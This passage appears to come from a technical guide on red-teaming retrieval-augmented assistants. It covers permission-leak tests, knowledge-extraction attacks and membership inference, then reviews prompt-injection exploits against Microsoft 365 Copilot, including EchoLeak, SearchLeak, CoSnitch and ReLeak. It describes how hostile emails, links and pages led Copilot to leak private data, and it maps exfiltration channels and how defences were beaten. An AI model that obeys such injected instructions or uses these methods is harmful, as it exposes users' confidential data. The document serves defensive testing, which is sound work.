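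Real documents gave lower figures. Thornton found forbidden items for 139 of 200 questions on 50,000 emails from the energy company Enron, divided by department, and for 17 of 200 on annual reports, divided by industry. The figures range from 8.5% to 95.4% depending on how the documents overlap, so an organisation can't estimate its own risk from them and has to run the test itself. It should repeat the test after any improvement to the search, since a better embedding model raised the synthetic figure to 99.4%.

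The experiment also gives the best available reason for checking the context, because a tester who read only the answers would have missed much of the leakage. Thornton passed contaminated contexts to several models and scored how much the leaked names appeared in their answers. On the synthetic documents, the score was 0.32 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.15 for DeepSeek-V3. On the Enron emails, no model scored above 0.13.

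Checking permissions again on every item that the graph adds reduced the risk to zero in all three collections and took less than a millisecond. It also cut the number of authorised items in the context from 94 to 56, because this version of the check removes every entry for a name. Thornton accepts the criticism that this amounts to switching off links through names. The check still worked when up to 5% of sensitivity labels were wrong, but only because the labels showing which group owned each document were correct. The invented company's lost HR label is closer to a wrong ownership label, so this result gives little reason to think the check would protect the company.

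If the invented company adopts a graph, its testers can mention the same fictitious supplier in one general canary and one HR canary, then ask about that supplier from the warehouse account. They should read the answers as well as search them for strings. Liu, Zhang and Wang found in *Exposing Privacy Risks in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that graph systems may release less of the original wording but are much more vulnerable to the extraction of names and the relationships between them.

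### The labelled emails of early 2026

Testing all 70 forbidden pairs would not have caught the Copilot fault that let the chat function read users' own sent and draft emails despite a Confidential label. The pairs test access rights, and the fault broke an exclusion rule without violating anyone's access rights.

Customers reported the fault on 21 January 2026, according to Office365ITPros. Microsoft's advisory is dated 3 February, and a fix was rolling out by 10 February. TahawulTech reports that a notice also appeared on a support site for National Health Service staff in England. The NHS told the BBC that the contents of the emails stayed with the people who had written them and that no patient information had been exposed. Windows Report's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Summarized Confidential Emails Despite DLP Policies* says the assistant read emails "without proper authorization". That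 is true of the assistant, but it could easily suggest that one employee saw another's mail, and none of these accounts gives evidence of that.

Office365ITPros thought Microsoft could easily have tested Sent Items, because confidential messages routinely end up there. It ran its Project Bunny test after the fix had arrived, so the block it observed could not show how the system had behaved in January.

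The invented company adds a few canaries that the assistant must withhold from everyone, and puts them in each test account's inbox, sent mail and drafts as well as in a shared folder. Bertram gives a sensible procedure for testing this kind of rule. The test account must be able to open the file, because otherwise its ordinary permissions would block access even if the exclusion failed. The tester asks a question before the rule takes effect, saves the answer, and asks again afterwards. If Copilot couldn't summarise the file the first time, its failure to do so the second time doesn't show that the rule works.

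### What test tools automate

Promptfoo, an open-source testing tool, can write questions, send them to an assistant and grade the replies. Promptfoo's *How to red team RAG applications* shows how to connect the tool to the search alone, to the model with a fixed set of documents, or to the whole application, which helps testers locate faults. The tester has to write a statement of purpose that includes what the assistant must never disclose, and the tool uses this statement to generate tests and grade the replies.

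Without that statement, a grader could mark a correct answer as a leak. For example, one of the sample tests in Promptfoo's *RAG Document Exfiltration Plugin* asks for the full text of a company's dress code. At the invented company, the dress code is in the staff handbook, and an employee who asks for it should get it. The plugin's criteria also apply to the response, so a test would pass if the assistant retrieved a forbidden chunk but didn't mention it, unless the tester added a check on the retrieved documents.

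The tools differ more in how they handle hostile documents. Promptfoo generates them, but the tester has to add them to the index. raginject, a narrower tool for retrieval systems, plants its documents in the real store, asks questions, removes the documents and scores whether the search retrieved them. An October 2026 comparison by raginject's makers describes garak as a scanner for weaknesses in models that sends its hidden-instruction tests as a single prompt. That kind of test doesn't test the search or its filter. The comparison lists PyRIT as a toolkit for automating red-team work, with a workflow for indirect prompt injection. Because the comparison comes from a competitor, its descriptions are worth checking against each tool's current documentation.

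None of these tools can determine who should be allowed to read which documents. They also help less than one might expect with the permission test, because the questions are plain and most of the grading only requires searching for a string. The invented company's tester writes the script in a day, but HR and legal take most of a week to agree on the 120 expected results, partly because they find they disagree about who may read old settlement agreements.

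## Testing how much can be copied out by asking questions

A system that passes the permission test can still let somebody with a stolen password copy what the account's owner is allowed to read. An extraction test measures how much text that person could copy, and how quickly.

The assistant retrieves five chunks per question, so 200 questions can retrieve at most 1,000 chunks, or 5% of the company's index. Coverage is the number of distinct chunks that an attack retrieves, divided by this maximum. The trigger rate is the share of questions that make the model reveal retrieved text. Cumulative leakage is the number of distinct chunks that the model reveals, divided by the same maximum.

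### Steering the search and getting the text repeated

Each query in a typical extraction attack combines steering text with a copying instruction. The steering text determines which chunks the system retrieves, and the copying instruction is meant to make the model repeat those chunks instead of using them to answer a question. If only the steering works, the attacker reaches new chunks but gets just a one-line answer drawn from them. The attacker gets the same chunks repeatedly when the model copies them but the steering fails.

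The copying instruction can also make it harder to control which documents are retrieved, because the search may embed the whole query, including the instruction. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *The Good and The Bad* that a very long instruction reduced the number of different documents retrieved. They suggest that the instruction took up so much of each query that the queries' embeddings became too similar.

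The simplest attacks take their steering text from a source unrelated to the target, such as random web pages. *Isolated but Exposed* (2026) contrasts them with feedback-driven attacks, which use text already extracted to choose the next question. Suppose the invented company's assistant reveals a passage about forklift training that names a supplier. An attack called Pirates of the RAG would pick out keywords such as the supplier's name and build new queries around them. RAG-Thief would use a second language model to guess how the passage continues, then use the guess to find the neighbouring chunk. DGEA would calculate an embedding far from everything extracted so far and assemble a string of words whose embedding is close to it.

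An attack can extract more text if its questions differ from one another as well as from the text already extracted. Qi, Sahu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)*, modified six attacks so that each new query also had to differ from the earlier queries. Average coverage rose for all six, in the best case from 56.9% to 71.8%.

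*ALDEN* (Lyu, He and colleagues, 2026) also estimates what the index contains. It groups keywords from earlier answers into topics and estimates each topic's share of the index. It gradually gives less weight to topics it has often visited, and chooses questions that differ from past ones. With 250 queries on medical conversations and a small Llama 2 model, ALDEN extracted 574 distinct chunks, compared with 445 for the next best attack. Choosing varied topics without the estimate gave 450, and the estimate alone gave 461, so most of the gain came from using both.

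These counts are better for comparing attacks than for estimating what share of an index would leak. The system retrieved three chunks per query, for a maximum of 750 in total, yet ALDEN's total including duplicates was 1,099. The result also assumes an attacker who knows the subject of the documents and a system without built-in defences.

### The demonstrations of 2024

Zeng and colleagues sent 250 queries to a system that held 500,000 Enron emails and ran on GPT-3.5. They took their steering text from random web pages. The search returned two emails per query, and 452 of a possible 500 were different. The model produced 208 distinct outputs that closely matched the stored text.

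*Follow My Instruction and Spill the Beans* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports tests on laboratory systems and then, in March 2024, on a commercial product. The researchers chose 25 GPTs, which are customised versions of ChatGPT that can search files uploaded by their makers. When they tried the laboratory attack, the GPTs refused or returned nothing. The researchers then studied how the product called its search tool and based a new attack on that. The new attack worked on all 25 GPTs, taking one query for 17 of them and two for the other eight.

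With 100 queries, they also copied 41.7% of a 77,000-word book from one GPT and 3.2% of a 1.57-million-word Wikipedia collection from another. More text leaked from the Wikipedia collection, about 50,000 words compared with 32,000 from the book. Reporting only the percentage can therefore make a leak from a large index look trivial.

These models are now several generations old, so the figures are out of date. The studies showed that extraction was possible, but each used its own models, documents and measures, so it was hard to tell whether a high score came from an effective attack or an easy target.

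### Six attacks on the same systems

*LeakDojo*, published in May 2026, compares six published attacks under the same conditions. It tests them on fourteen models and four collections of scientific, medical, financial and email text. Each attack had 200 queries, with five chunks retrieved per query. This is much better evidence than the 2024 demonstrations, although Google and OpenAI have since released newer models.

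The main finding is that cumulative leakage is close to the trigger rate multiplied by coverage, as the results for the Enron emails show.

| Attack | Model | Trigger rate | Coverage | Product | Measured leakage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pirates of the RAG | Gemini-3-flash | 100% | 88.4% | 88.4% | 88.3% |
| RAG-Thief | DeepSeek-V3 | 97.3% | 74.8% | 72.8% | 64.4% |
| Pirates of the RAG | DeepSeek-V3 | 12.0% | 75.4% | 9.0% | 6.8% |

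The product is almost exact for Gemini-3-flash and about eight points too high for RAG-Thief on DeepSeek-V3. One likely reason for the overestimate is that a query counts as a success if the model reveals any one of the five chunks, so the trigger rate doesn't reflect the chunks the model left out. The highest figure represents only about 883 of the 577,401 emails in the collection, or 0.15%.

Pirates of the RAG did much worse than RAG-Thief on DeepSeek-V3, mainly because the model rarely followed the attack's copying instruction. The attack's search still found many new emails. DeepSeek-V3 followed RAG-Thief's instruction nearly every time. On GPT-5.1 the order was reversed, with leakage of 83.2% for Pirates of the RAG and 3.3% for RAG-Thief. A red team that tried only one of these attacks could have wrongly judged one of the two models fairly safe.

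*LeakDojo* also paired every steering method with every copying instruction, using one model and the scientific collection. The product was close to the measured leakage in most pairs. However, one steering method's coverage ranged from 18.5% to 48.1% depending on the copying instruction, which fits the interference that Zeng and colleagues noticed. Testers can study the two parts separately to find an assistant's weaknesses, but they should measure the final combination as a whole.

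### How the model and the search affect leakage

Models that are better at following instructions tend to leak more, presumably because the attack is itself an instruction. *LeakDojo* reports a correlation of *r* = 0.578 (*p* = 0.039) between the trigger rate and the score on IFEval, a test of instruction-following. Differences in IFEval scores therefore account for only about a third of the variation between models (*r*² = 0.33). On the Enron emails, an attack with random web text extracted 69.5% from GPT-5.1 and 10.4% from Qwen-3-8B, although their IFEval scores are almost identical (86.3 and 86.5).

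An organisation therefore can't judge its risk from a benchmark, and has to repeat the test whenever it changes the model. Suppose an attack on the invented company's assistant has 70% coverage and a 60% trigger rate, so 200 questions should extract about 420 chunks. If a new model raises the trigger rate to 95%, the same attack should extract about 665, even though the search and the documents are the same.

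Changes to the search can also affect how much can be copied out. A query rewriter is a language model that turns a user's question into several variants before the search runs. In *LeakDojo*'s experiments, adding one raised average coverage and narrowed the gap between good and bad attacks, because even clumsy steering text brought back a wide range of chunks. Adding a reranker made no significant difference. Microsoft's agentic retrieval also splits a request into several queries, so it could have a similar effect to a query rewriter. A company that wants to switch it on should measure coverage before and after.

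Leakage was higher in set-ups with more faithful answers, meaning answers that stick more closely to the retrieved text. A company can't simply give up faithfulness to reduce leakage, because faithful answers are the main reason for building a retrieval-augmented assistant.

### Ordinary questions against optimised text

Some attacks use queries that no employee would type. In DGEA, for example, a program chooses the steering text for its embedding, regardless of what the words mean to a human reader. IKEA instead uses questions that look like normal requests for information and contain no instruction to copy text.

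Qi, Sahu and colleagues compared both kinds of attack under the same conditions, on four collections ranging from medical conversations to Harry Potter. Without defences, optimised text covered much more of the index. DGEA averaged 60.9% coverage, against 24.5% for IKEA and 26.5% for CopyBreak, a natural-language attack from the team behind RAG-Thief.

DGEA's lead depends on knowing which embedding model the system uses. When the researchers optimised the text for one embedding model and ran the search with another, DGEA's coverage dropped sharply, while IKEA and CopyBreak did about as well as before. A string of words tuned to one embedding model's numbers may not keep its meaning in another, as a natural sentence does. This may also explain why DGEA's coverage was only 5 to 17% in *LeakDojo*, where attackers don't know how the system works.

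A newer attack weakens the case for treating optimised text as a threat only from insiders. *SNAPRAG* (Coşğun, Küpçü and colleagues, 2026) starts from chunks that the assistant has already revealed and changes some of their words. It uses a local embedding model, different from the target's, to measure how far each altered text is from everything seen so far. The attack recovered up to 96.9% of a collection within a fixed number of queries, without knowing the target's embedding model. It also needed up to 6.77 times fewer queries than rival attacks to extract half a collection. These are best cases, but they show that an organisation shouldn't rely on keeping its embedding model secret.

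IKEA's weakness is that the answers it gets copy little of the stored text. Qi, Sahu and colleagues ran it on a Vietnamese medical collection, where it reached 24.2% coverage but scored only 2 out of 100 for overlap between the answers and the stored wording. If the disclosure policy protects facts as well as wording, a tester who counts only copied text will underrate this kind of attack.

### Documents, chunks and graph triplets

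The benchmark also compared the same material stored as whole documents, as fixed-length chunks with a 20% overlap, and as graph triplets. A triplet records two named things and the relationship between them, such as an employee and a date linked by a dismissal. The researchers measured how many key pieces of private information an attack retrieved per token of text.

By this measure, fixed-length chunks exposed the least and triplets the most. Chunking breaks up a document's account of events, and overlapping chunks fill part of each search's results with repeated text. Triplets contain little besides the facts an attacker wants. The measure is per token, so it doesn't show that a graph leaks more in total, only that an attacker gets more from each line of output. An organisation that adds a knowledge graph needs a new extraction test, as well as the check for forbidden links in the permission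 test.

How an organisation splits text into chunks also affects how readily a model copies it. Qi, Zhang and colleagues found that, for the same amount of retrieved text, a small Mistral model copied more from a few long chunks than from many short ones. It also copied more when chunks ended at the end of a sentence. Coherent chunks are generally easier for people to use, so I would not recommend making them worse just to make copying harder.

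### Telling private text from the model's own

An answer often mixes retrieved facts with general knowledge from the model's training, so an attacker who receives a page about arthritis may not know which sentences describe a real patient. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) address this in *Fine-Grained Privacy Extraction from Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems by Exploiting Knowledge Asymmetry* by putting the same question to a language model that has no access to the documents.

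Their program splits both answers into sentences and matches each of the assistant's sentences to the closest one in the other answer. A second program checks whether the matched sentences agree or contradict each other, since an embedding model can give "safe" and "unsafe" similar representations. A small classifier then marks the sentences that probably came from private documents. It found over 90% of them in medical conversations and in emails, and about 80% in a collection that covered several subjects.

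These percentages refer to private sentences within the answers and don't measure how much of an index an attacker could copy. The experiment used only 30 queries per collection. The classifier had to learn from labelled examples, which the researchers made by comparing answers with the retrieved chunks. An outsider can't see those chunks and would have to build a similar system to practise on. The invented company's testers have the logs, so they don't need the method to score their results, but they should assume that a determined thief can separate the valuable sentences from the padding.

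### Testing whether a document is in the index

In membership inference, the attacker already has a document, or something close to it, and only wants to know whether it is in the index. The other side in a legal dispute might have an internal memo from the invented company and want to know whether the company's lawyers have it on file. A publisher could use membership inference to check whether a company has indexed its books without a licence.

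Early methods hid some words of the document and asked the assistant to fill them in, or measured how closely an answer resembled the document. The survey *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026) cites evidence that resemblance does not directly show membership. *DCMI* (2025) identifies one cause: an index can return similar documents when the one in question is absent. For example, a dozen HR letters may share a template and differ only in a name and a date.

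*Five Queries Are Enough* (Nguyen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) asks the assistant five open questions based on a document. It splits each answer into separate claims and uses a language-inference model to check whether the document supports each one. If the document is in the index, the answers should contain specific facts from it. Otherwise, the assistant will probably get the details wrong or say that it doesn't know.

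The attack reached an AUC of up to 0.991, compared with up to 0.915 for an earlier attack that uses yes-or-no questions. AUC is the probability that a document from the index gets a higher score than one from outside it, so guessing would give 0.5. The attacker sees only the final answers but must already have the candidate document, a requirement that Chen and colleagues consider unrealistic for most private collections.

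Other work relaxes some of these conditions. Kulkarni, Koskela and Zumot (2026), in *Membership Inference Attacks for Retrieval Based In-Context Learning for Document Question Answering*, give the attacker only a paraphrase of the text, and their attacks beat three earlier ones in many cases. *E-MIA* (2026) points out that an attacker may be able to infer membership even if the assistant never reveals any text word for word. *ImageAuditor* (2026) extends the technique to image indexes and reaches an AUC above 0.8 after four queries.

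A method with a high AUC can still produce many false alarms when few of the candidate documents are in the index. Suppose an attacker tests 1,000 documents, 10 of which are in the index. If the method recognises 90% of those 10 and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, it will give 9 correct hits and about 50 false ones. This makes it poorly suited to searching through thousands of guesses. A positive result is much more reliable when the attacker tests a single memo and already has good reason to suspect that it is in the index.

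The invented company can test this with 40 fictitious letters on the same template, 20 in the HR collection and 20 that never enter the index. Testers first ask five questions about each letter from the HR account, to check that the method distinguishes the two groups. They then ask the same 200 questions from the warehouse account. If the permission filter works and refusals don't vary, these answers should give no clue to which letters are in the index.

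### Why a product needs a different test

Most of these experiments leave out much of what surrounds a real assistant. The systems in *LeakDojo*, ALDEN and the benchmark by Qi, Sahu and colleagues each search one collection for one attacker, without a permission filter. The documents are public, and some models may have seen them in training. Qi, Zhang and colleagues found that Llama 2 models reproduced Harry Potter more completely than recent Wikipedia articles, by an average of 9 points out of 100. Results on famous texts could therefore overstate how much a model would copy from a company's own files.

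The published percentages don't predict what a particular product will leak, but that doesn't mean the product is safe. The 25 GPTs had protections that defeated the laboratory attack, and the attack worked on all of them once the researchers adapted it. *LeakDojo* likewise found that a filter on incoming questions stopped most standard attacks but not reworded ones.

The invented company's testers should therefore work through the normal interface, with the usual controls switched on. They can begin with published attacks as a baseline, but should keep most of their allotted questions for versions adapted to whatever the assistant refuses. Testing all 36 combinations of six steering methods and six copying instructions would take 7,200 questions, at 200 per combination. Testing each method with one standard instruction, and each instruction with one standard method, takes at most 12 runs,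 or 2,400 questions. The testers can then try the most promising pairs in full.

They should also repeat the important runs. *LeakDojo* tested one attack at five settings of the model's randomness, and leakage ranged from 39.4% to 56.5% with no steady trend. *LeakDojo* treats this effect as small, but a 17-point gap could easily hide the benefit of a new control. In a feedback-driven attack, one different answer can change every later question.

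Many of these attacks use a second language model that reads the stolen text to write the questions. Like an automated grader, it should therefore run on the company's own machines.

Additional queries eventually reach less new material. In a longer *LeakDojo* run, Pirates of the RAG had reached 30.4% of a collection after 500 queries, 47.0% after 1,000 and 83.7% after 6,000, with the last 1,000 adding only 1.5 points. The invented company's testers can plot the number of new chunks after every 100 questions and stop when the line flattens, or when the blue team notices the warehouse employee's queries and asks about them.

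## Testing with hostile documents: the record of Microsoft 365 Copilot

Indirect prompt injection requires only a hostile document or email that the assistant retrieves when an employee asks a question. The attacker doesn't need an account or the hundreds of questions it takes to copy out an index. Since 2025, security companies have published several attacks of this kind on Microsoft 365 Copilot, in enough detail to show which safeguards failed.

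### From an email to a leak

Indirect prompt injection leaks a file only if five steps all succeed:

1. The hostile text enters the index.
2. The search retrieves it in response to an innocent question.
3. The model obeys it.
4. The model reaches private data, either in its context or through another search.
5. The data leaves through an outbound channel.

The permission filter doesn't stop the fourth step if the question comes from someone with access, such as one of the invented company's lawyers.

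The attacker usually can't see the assistant's answers and has to guess what employees will ask. But sending emails costs almost nothing, and one success may be enough.

If a tester sends a hostile email, asks a question and sees no leak, the model may have ignored the email's instructions, or a spam filter may have caught the email. Or the question may not have matched the email, in which case another employee's question might match it later. The testers therefore need to find out where the attack stopped.

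### Testing one step at a time

The invented company's testers use the copy of the assistant, an outside mailbox and a web server that the company owns. Their documents contain unique strings and harmless requests, so an accidental success does no damage. For each step, they make sure the earlier ones have succeeded.

| Step | Test | Sign of success for an attacker | Invented result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
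| Entry | Send 20 marked emails from outside | The string appears in the index | 16 of 20 |
| Retrieval | Ask 100 questions that lawyers have asked before | The context contains a marked chunk | 30 of 100 |
| Obedience | Put a marked chunk in the context, with a request to add a nonsense word to the answer | The answer contains the word | 12 of 100 |
| Private data | Do the same, but request the invented sum from a legal canary | The answer contains the sum | 6 of 100 |
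| Outbound channel | Display a prepared answer with an image address on the company's server | The server receives a request | No request |

For the entry test, the testers put strings in the body of some emails, in attachments to others, and in text a person wouldn't see, such as white letters on a white page, to find out which parts the ingestion software keeps. The outbound test doesn't need a model, because the browser treats an image address the same way whether a model or a person wrote it.

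The obedience test's 12% result applies only to one request and one wording. A model may readily add a nonsense word but refuse to reveal a settlement figure, or a cleverer email may succeed where the testers' plain one fails. The private-data test is closer to a real attack while still using only fictitious data.

In this example, only the image block prevents a leak. If a developer later allowed images from any site, about 1.8% of the lawyers' questions (0.30 × 0.06) would leak something. At 50 questions a day, a single email would cause an average of 0.9 leaks a day. An end-to-end test run before the change would have found no leak, so it would not have shown that preventing leaks depended on that one setting.

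The multiplication is valid only if the steps don't affect one another, and they often do. The testers therefore still need some end-to-end runs. A large public contest shows how far off the multiplied figure can be.

### LLMail-Inject, a contest with 839 participants

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which 839 people attempted 461,640 attacks on a simulated email assistant. Several of the organisers worked at Microsoft. Participants wrote emails, which the assistant read along with other messages when it answered a simulated user's fixed request, such as one for a summary of recent messages. An attack succeeded if the assistant used its email tool to send a specified message to a specified address.

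The contest had four levels. In two, the hostile email was always in the context. In the other two, a search selected the ten most relevant emails, so the attacker also had to get the email retrieved. Only the hardest level involved private data, since it required the message to include a profit forecast from another email.

Participants couldn't see the assistant's answers, but they knew how the defences worked and learned after each attempt which steps had succeeded. Failed attempts carried no penalty. Real attackers seldom have these advantages. The contest also made the first and last steps of an attack easier, because every email entered the database and the assistant already had an outbound channel.

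The first phase ran from December 2024 to February 2025 and drew about 371,000 attempts. The hostile email reached the assistant's context in 362,000 of them, and detectors failed to flag 180,000. The assistant used its email tool in 7,200 of the unflagged attempts. It sent the right content to the right address in 3,000, less than 1% of all attempts.

Of the 183,000 emails that the detectors flagged, 34,000 (about 19%) made the assistant use the tool, compared with 4% of the unflagged emails. Emails forceful enough to make the model act seem to have been easier to detect as well. If evading detection and triggering the tool were independent, 5.6% of emails would have done both, but only 2% did.

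The success rate per attempt is also a poor measure of how well a defence resists a determined attacker, because it includes every team's failed attempts. Abdelnabi and colleagues therefore also calculated the share of teams that eventually beat each defence. These are the results for the hardest level with GPT-4o-mini.

| Defence | How it works | Teams that beat it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text classifier | Looks for text that resembles an attack | 60.0% |
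| Spotlighting | Marks the emails as data and tells the model not to follow instructions in them | 52.9% |
| TaskTracker | Checks the model's activations for signs that its task has changed | 44.0% |
| Judge model | Asks a language model whether an email contains an attack | 31.8% |
| All four together | An attack must get past every one | 16.6% |

The judge model also took the most attempts to beat. Teams that succeeded against it had made an average of 506 earlier attempts across the levels, compared with 159 for TaskTracker and 89 for the text classifier, though the numbers varied enormously between teams. The classifier's poor result is quite credible because it was a Microsoft product and Microsoft researchers took part in the study.

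For the second phase, in March and April 2025, the organisers strengthened the defences and blocked close copies of earlier attacks. Nobody beat GPT-4o-mini when all the defences were combined. This is the contest's best result for defenders, but the organisers changed so much at once that they can't tell which change helped. They also dropped the two levels with a search, including the one where attackers had to steal the profit forecast.

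GPT-4o-mini was hardest to attack when its context held only two emails, although the hostile email's position also differed between levels. In the obedience test, testers should therefore put the marked chunk among the usual number of other chunks rather than show it to the model alone.

After the contest, Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed the attacks on models that the participants had never targeted, counting any unauthorised use of the tool as a success. The attacks worked 58% of the time on GPT-4o, 47% on GPT-5 mini and 22.8% on GPT-5. They worked 32% of the time on Meta SecAlign, a model trained specifically to resist prompt injection, although attacks in earlier benchmarks had succeeded against it less than 5% of the time. The researchers also had a model write 500 new attacks based on the successful ones. Ten of them worked on GPT-5.2 and 90 on the smaller GPT-5.4-mini.

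All of these models have successors, so the percentages are dated. The gap between benchmark scores and results against human-written attacks is a good reason to distrust a supplier who offers only benchmark scores. The attempts are public, and a red team can adapt them for its own copy of an assistant.

### EchoLeak

The EchoLeak attack, disclosed in June 2025, completed all five steps against a real product. Ravia (2025) explains in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* how researchers at Aim Security carried it out.

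Microsoft 365 Copilot searches its user's mailbox, so the attacker only had to send an email, from any address. The researchers wrote a long email with sections on common workplace subjects, so that if the system split it into chunks, each chunk could match a different question. Microsoft's classifier for injected instructions missed the email because the text appeared to address a human reader and never mentioned an AI. The hidden instructions then directed the model to take sensitive material from its context and put it in a web address.

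Copilot had two safeguards to stop its answers from leaking data. It removed outside links and images from answers, but missed some that used a less common notation. The browser also blocked images from sites that weren't on an approved list, but the list included a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch an outside address on request. The data went to this service as part of an image request, and the service passed it on to the attacker's server.

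The attack was "zero-click" because the victim didn't have to open the email or click on anything, though they did have to ask Copilot a question that made it retrieve the email. Ravia thinks the crucial fault was that text from outside the organisation could direct the model to use data from inside it, and calls this an "LLM scope violation".

Aim found the flaw and told Microsoft about it in January 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025). Microsoft fixed it before Aim published the details. Ravia doesn't explain the fix, but reports that no customer setting would have prevented the attack and that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected.

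Willison (2025), in a blog post, was less struck by the novelty because similar attacks had already appeared in a dozen products. Copilot combined private data, hostile text and a way to send data out, which Willison calls the "lethal trifecta".

### SearchLeak

*SearchLeak*, published on 15 June 2026 by Varonis, another security company, describes an attack that used a link instead of a hostile document. The link opened Microsoft 365 Copilot's search page and could contain text that the model would treat as an instruction. The attacker therefore skipped the entry and retrieval steps, but the victim had to click the link once. Because it led to a genuine Microsoft address, a careful employee had little reason to distrust it and a typical link filter was unlikely to block it.

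Copilot then searched the victim's mailbox and put the title of an email in an image address. Titles can be valuable because some contain login codes. Microsoft had a safeguard that turned such images into harmless text, but it ran only once the answer was complete. By then the browser, which displayed the answer as it arrived, had already requested the image. The request went to Bing, which was on the approved list, and Bing's image search fetched the attacker's address.

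Microsoft repaired the flaw and rated it critical. The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) gives more moderate numerical scores of 6.5 out of 10 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database. Varonis doesn't describe the repair or say whether anyone had misused the flaw.

A tester who read only the finished answer would have missed SearchLeak. The answer would have shown the image safely converted to text, but the data had already reached someone else's server.

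### CoSnitch

Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) concerns Copilot Personal, Microsoft's consumer assistant, although people often count it as part of Microsoft 365 Copilot's record. It still matters to employers whose staff connect Copilot Personal to accounts containing work email or files.

Here too, the victim had to click a link, which made Copilot carry out the attacker's instructions as soon as the page loaded. Copilot could then search the victim's connected email, files and calendar, and send what it found to an outside server through its ordinary function for fetching web pages. In a separate attack, the victim asked Copilot to summarise a web page, and instructions hidden in the page changed Copilot's long-term memory. The changes could influence later conversations until the user deleted them.

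Varonis found the entry point by asking Copilot why a link could not start a request automatically. Varonis followed up on each explanation, and Copilot eventually described an undocumented setting that let a link do so. Red teams can try similar questions on their own assistants, as long as they check the answers, because a model can invent technical details.

Varonis reported CoSnitch in December 2025, and Microsoft patched it on its own servers on 18 August 2026. Varonis saw no evidence of misuse. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* notes that the nature of the fix is not public.

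STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-26133* (2026) lists another injection flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which Microsoft fixed and recorded as not exploited. In the same year, Rubrik Zero Labs used a hostile document to make Copilot run code and escape the isolated environment meant to contain it.

### ReLeak

The team that discovered EchoLeak, renamed Cato AI Labs after Cato Networks bought Aim, tested Copilot again in 2026. On 3 December, Simonovich (2026) announced three more zero-click attacks in *ReLeak*. Each began with an email that the victim didn't have to open. When the victim later asked Copilot an ordinary work question, the search retrieved the email and the model followed the instructions in it. Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, reports that Microsoft's protections against injected prompts stopped none of the three.

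The attacks differed in how the data got out.

- Images. Copilot put the data in an image address, and Bing passed it on to an outside server. Antipov (2026), in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать*, a Russian report on the findings, points out that SearchLeak had used a similar channel but required a click. Microsoft patched this route on 15 November.

- Generated files. Copilot created a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file with the data inside a link. Microsoft's servers later processed the file in the background and contacted the address. In tests, this happened between one and eight minutes after the conversation ended, even if nobody opened the file. Microsoft patched it on 11 November.

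- Code. Copilot can run small programs in a sandbox, an isolated environment that should have no network access. Microsoft's documentation promises that no traffic can enter or leave, but the researchers got around the restriction and sent data straight out. Microsoft patched this flaw first, on 17 September. Its severity score rose from 7.4 to 8.6 after a review.

Microsoft made all three repairs on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Cato knew of no affected customers or real attacks when it published. The introduction to Faisal's article attributes this assurance to Microsoft, but its body attributes it to Cato. The difference matters because Microsoft, unlike Cato, can examine the server logs.

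The researchers had AI agents write test cases, study Copilot's refusals and adjust the next attempt. This reduces the work of searching for new attack routes, for red teams and presumably for criminals.

### Outbound channels to test

These attacks used several channels that a company might not think of as ways to send data out. The invented company can test each one by trying to send a meaningless string through it to a server the company controls.

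| Outbound channel | Found in | Harmless test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Image in an answer | EchoLeak, SearchLeak, ReLeak | Display the image while the answer is still arriving, and check the server's log |
| Approved site that fetches other addresses | EchoLeak, SearchLeak, ReLeak | Ask each approved site to fetch a marked address |
| Web page that the assistant reads | CoSnitch | Request a summary of a page with the string in its address |
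| File that the assistant creates | ReLeak | Create a file with a marked link, leave it closed and keep watching the log |
| Code that the assistant runs | ReLeak | Run a short program that tries to contact the server |

The log is better evidence than the screen in all five tests. The testers should keep logging for at least an hour after the last question, since a file can cause a request after the conversation ends. They should also try a link that opens the assistant with a prompt already entered, to see whether anything runs before the employee presses a key.

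Varonis warns that data could leak even through an approved site if that site fetches addresses supplied by a user. The invented company's list of approved sites might include a translation service or a tool that generates previews of web pages, both of which do this. The testers would have to find out what each site does, because they couldn't rely on its name.

A company that uses Microsoft 365 Copilot has fewer ways to test it than a company that runs its own assistant. It can't put a chunk directly into Copilot's context or see everything the model received. It can still send itself a marked email and, where Microsoft's terms permit, try some of the outbound tests. Otherwise it has to trust that Microsoft's server-side fixes work.

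### Has Copilot become safer?

Cato's researchers concluded that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. Microsoft can answer that it closed every one of these reported attacks and that nobody has shown a real theft through any of them. Both positions fit the evidence, because Microsoft can fix each flaw without removing the conditions that allow the next one.

Bing's history supports Cato. The list of Copilot's approved image sites in Ravia's 2025 article included Bing. A year later, SearchLeak used Bing to carry data out. Cato reported its own attack through Bing between 29 July and 20 August 2026, after Varonis announced that SearchLeak was fixed. Microsoft's repair seems to have blocked one way of using Bing without removing the underlying problem.

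The model also followed instructions in hidden text in both EchoLeak and ReLeak. That is less surprising if David C is right that prompt injection may never have a complete remedy. Nobody else has solved the problem either, so it would be unreasonable to blame Microsoft for failing to. It is fairer to judge Microsoft on how well it secures outbound channels, because software can block a request to an unknown server whatever the email says.

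The number of discoveries is a poor measure of progress. More researchers may have been looking in 2026, and their AI agents let them try more ideas. Copilot had also gained functions, such as creating files and running code, that gave attackers new channels. The count could therefore rise even as protection of the older functions improved, but customers who use the new functions would still be exposed to the added risk.

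Repair times don't show a clear trend. EchoLeak took about five months from report to publication of the fix, and CoSnitch about eight. Microsoft took four to seven weeks to close ReLeak's code route and roughly 12 to 16 weeks to close the other two routes. An attacker who independently found one of these flaws could have used it throughout the corresponding period.

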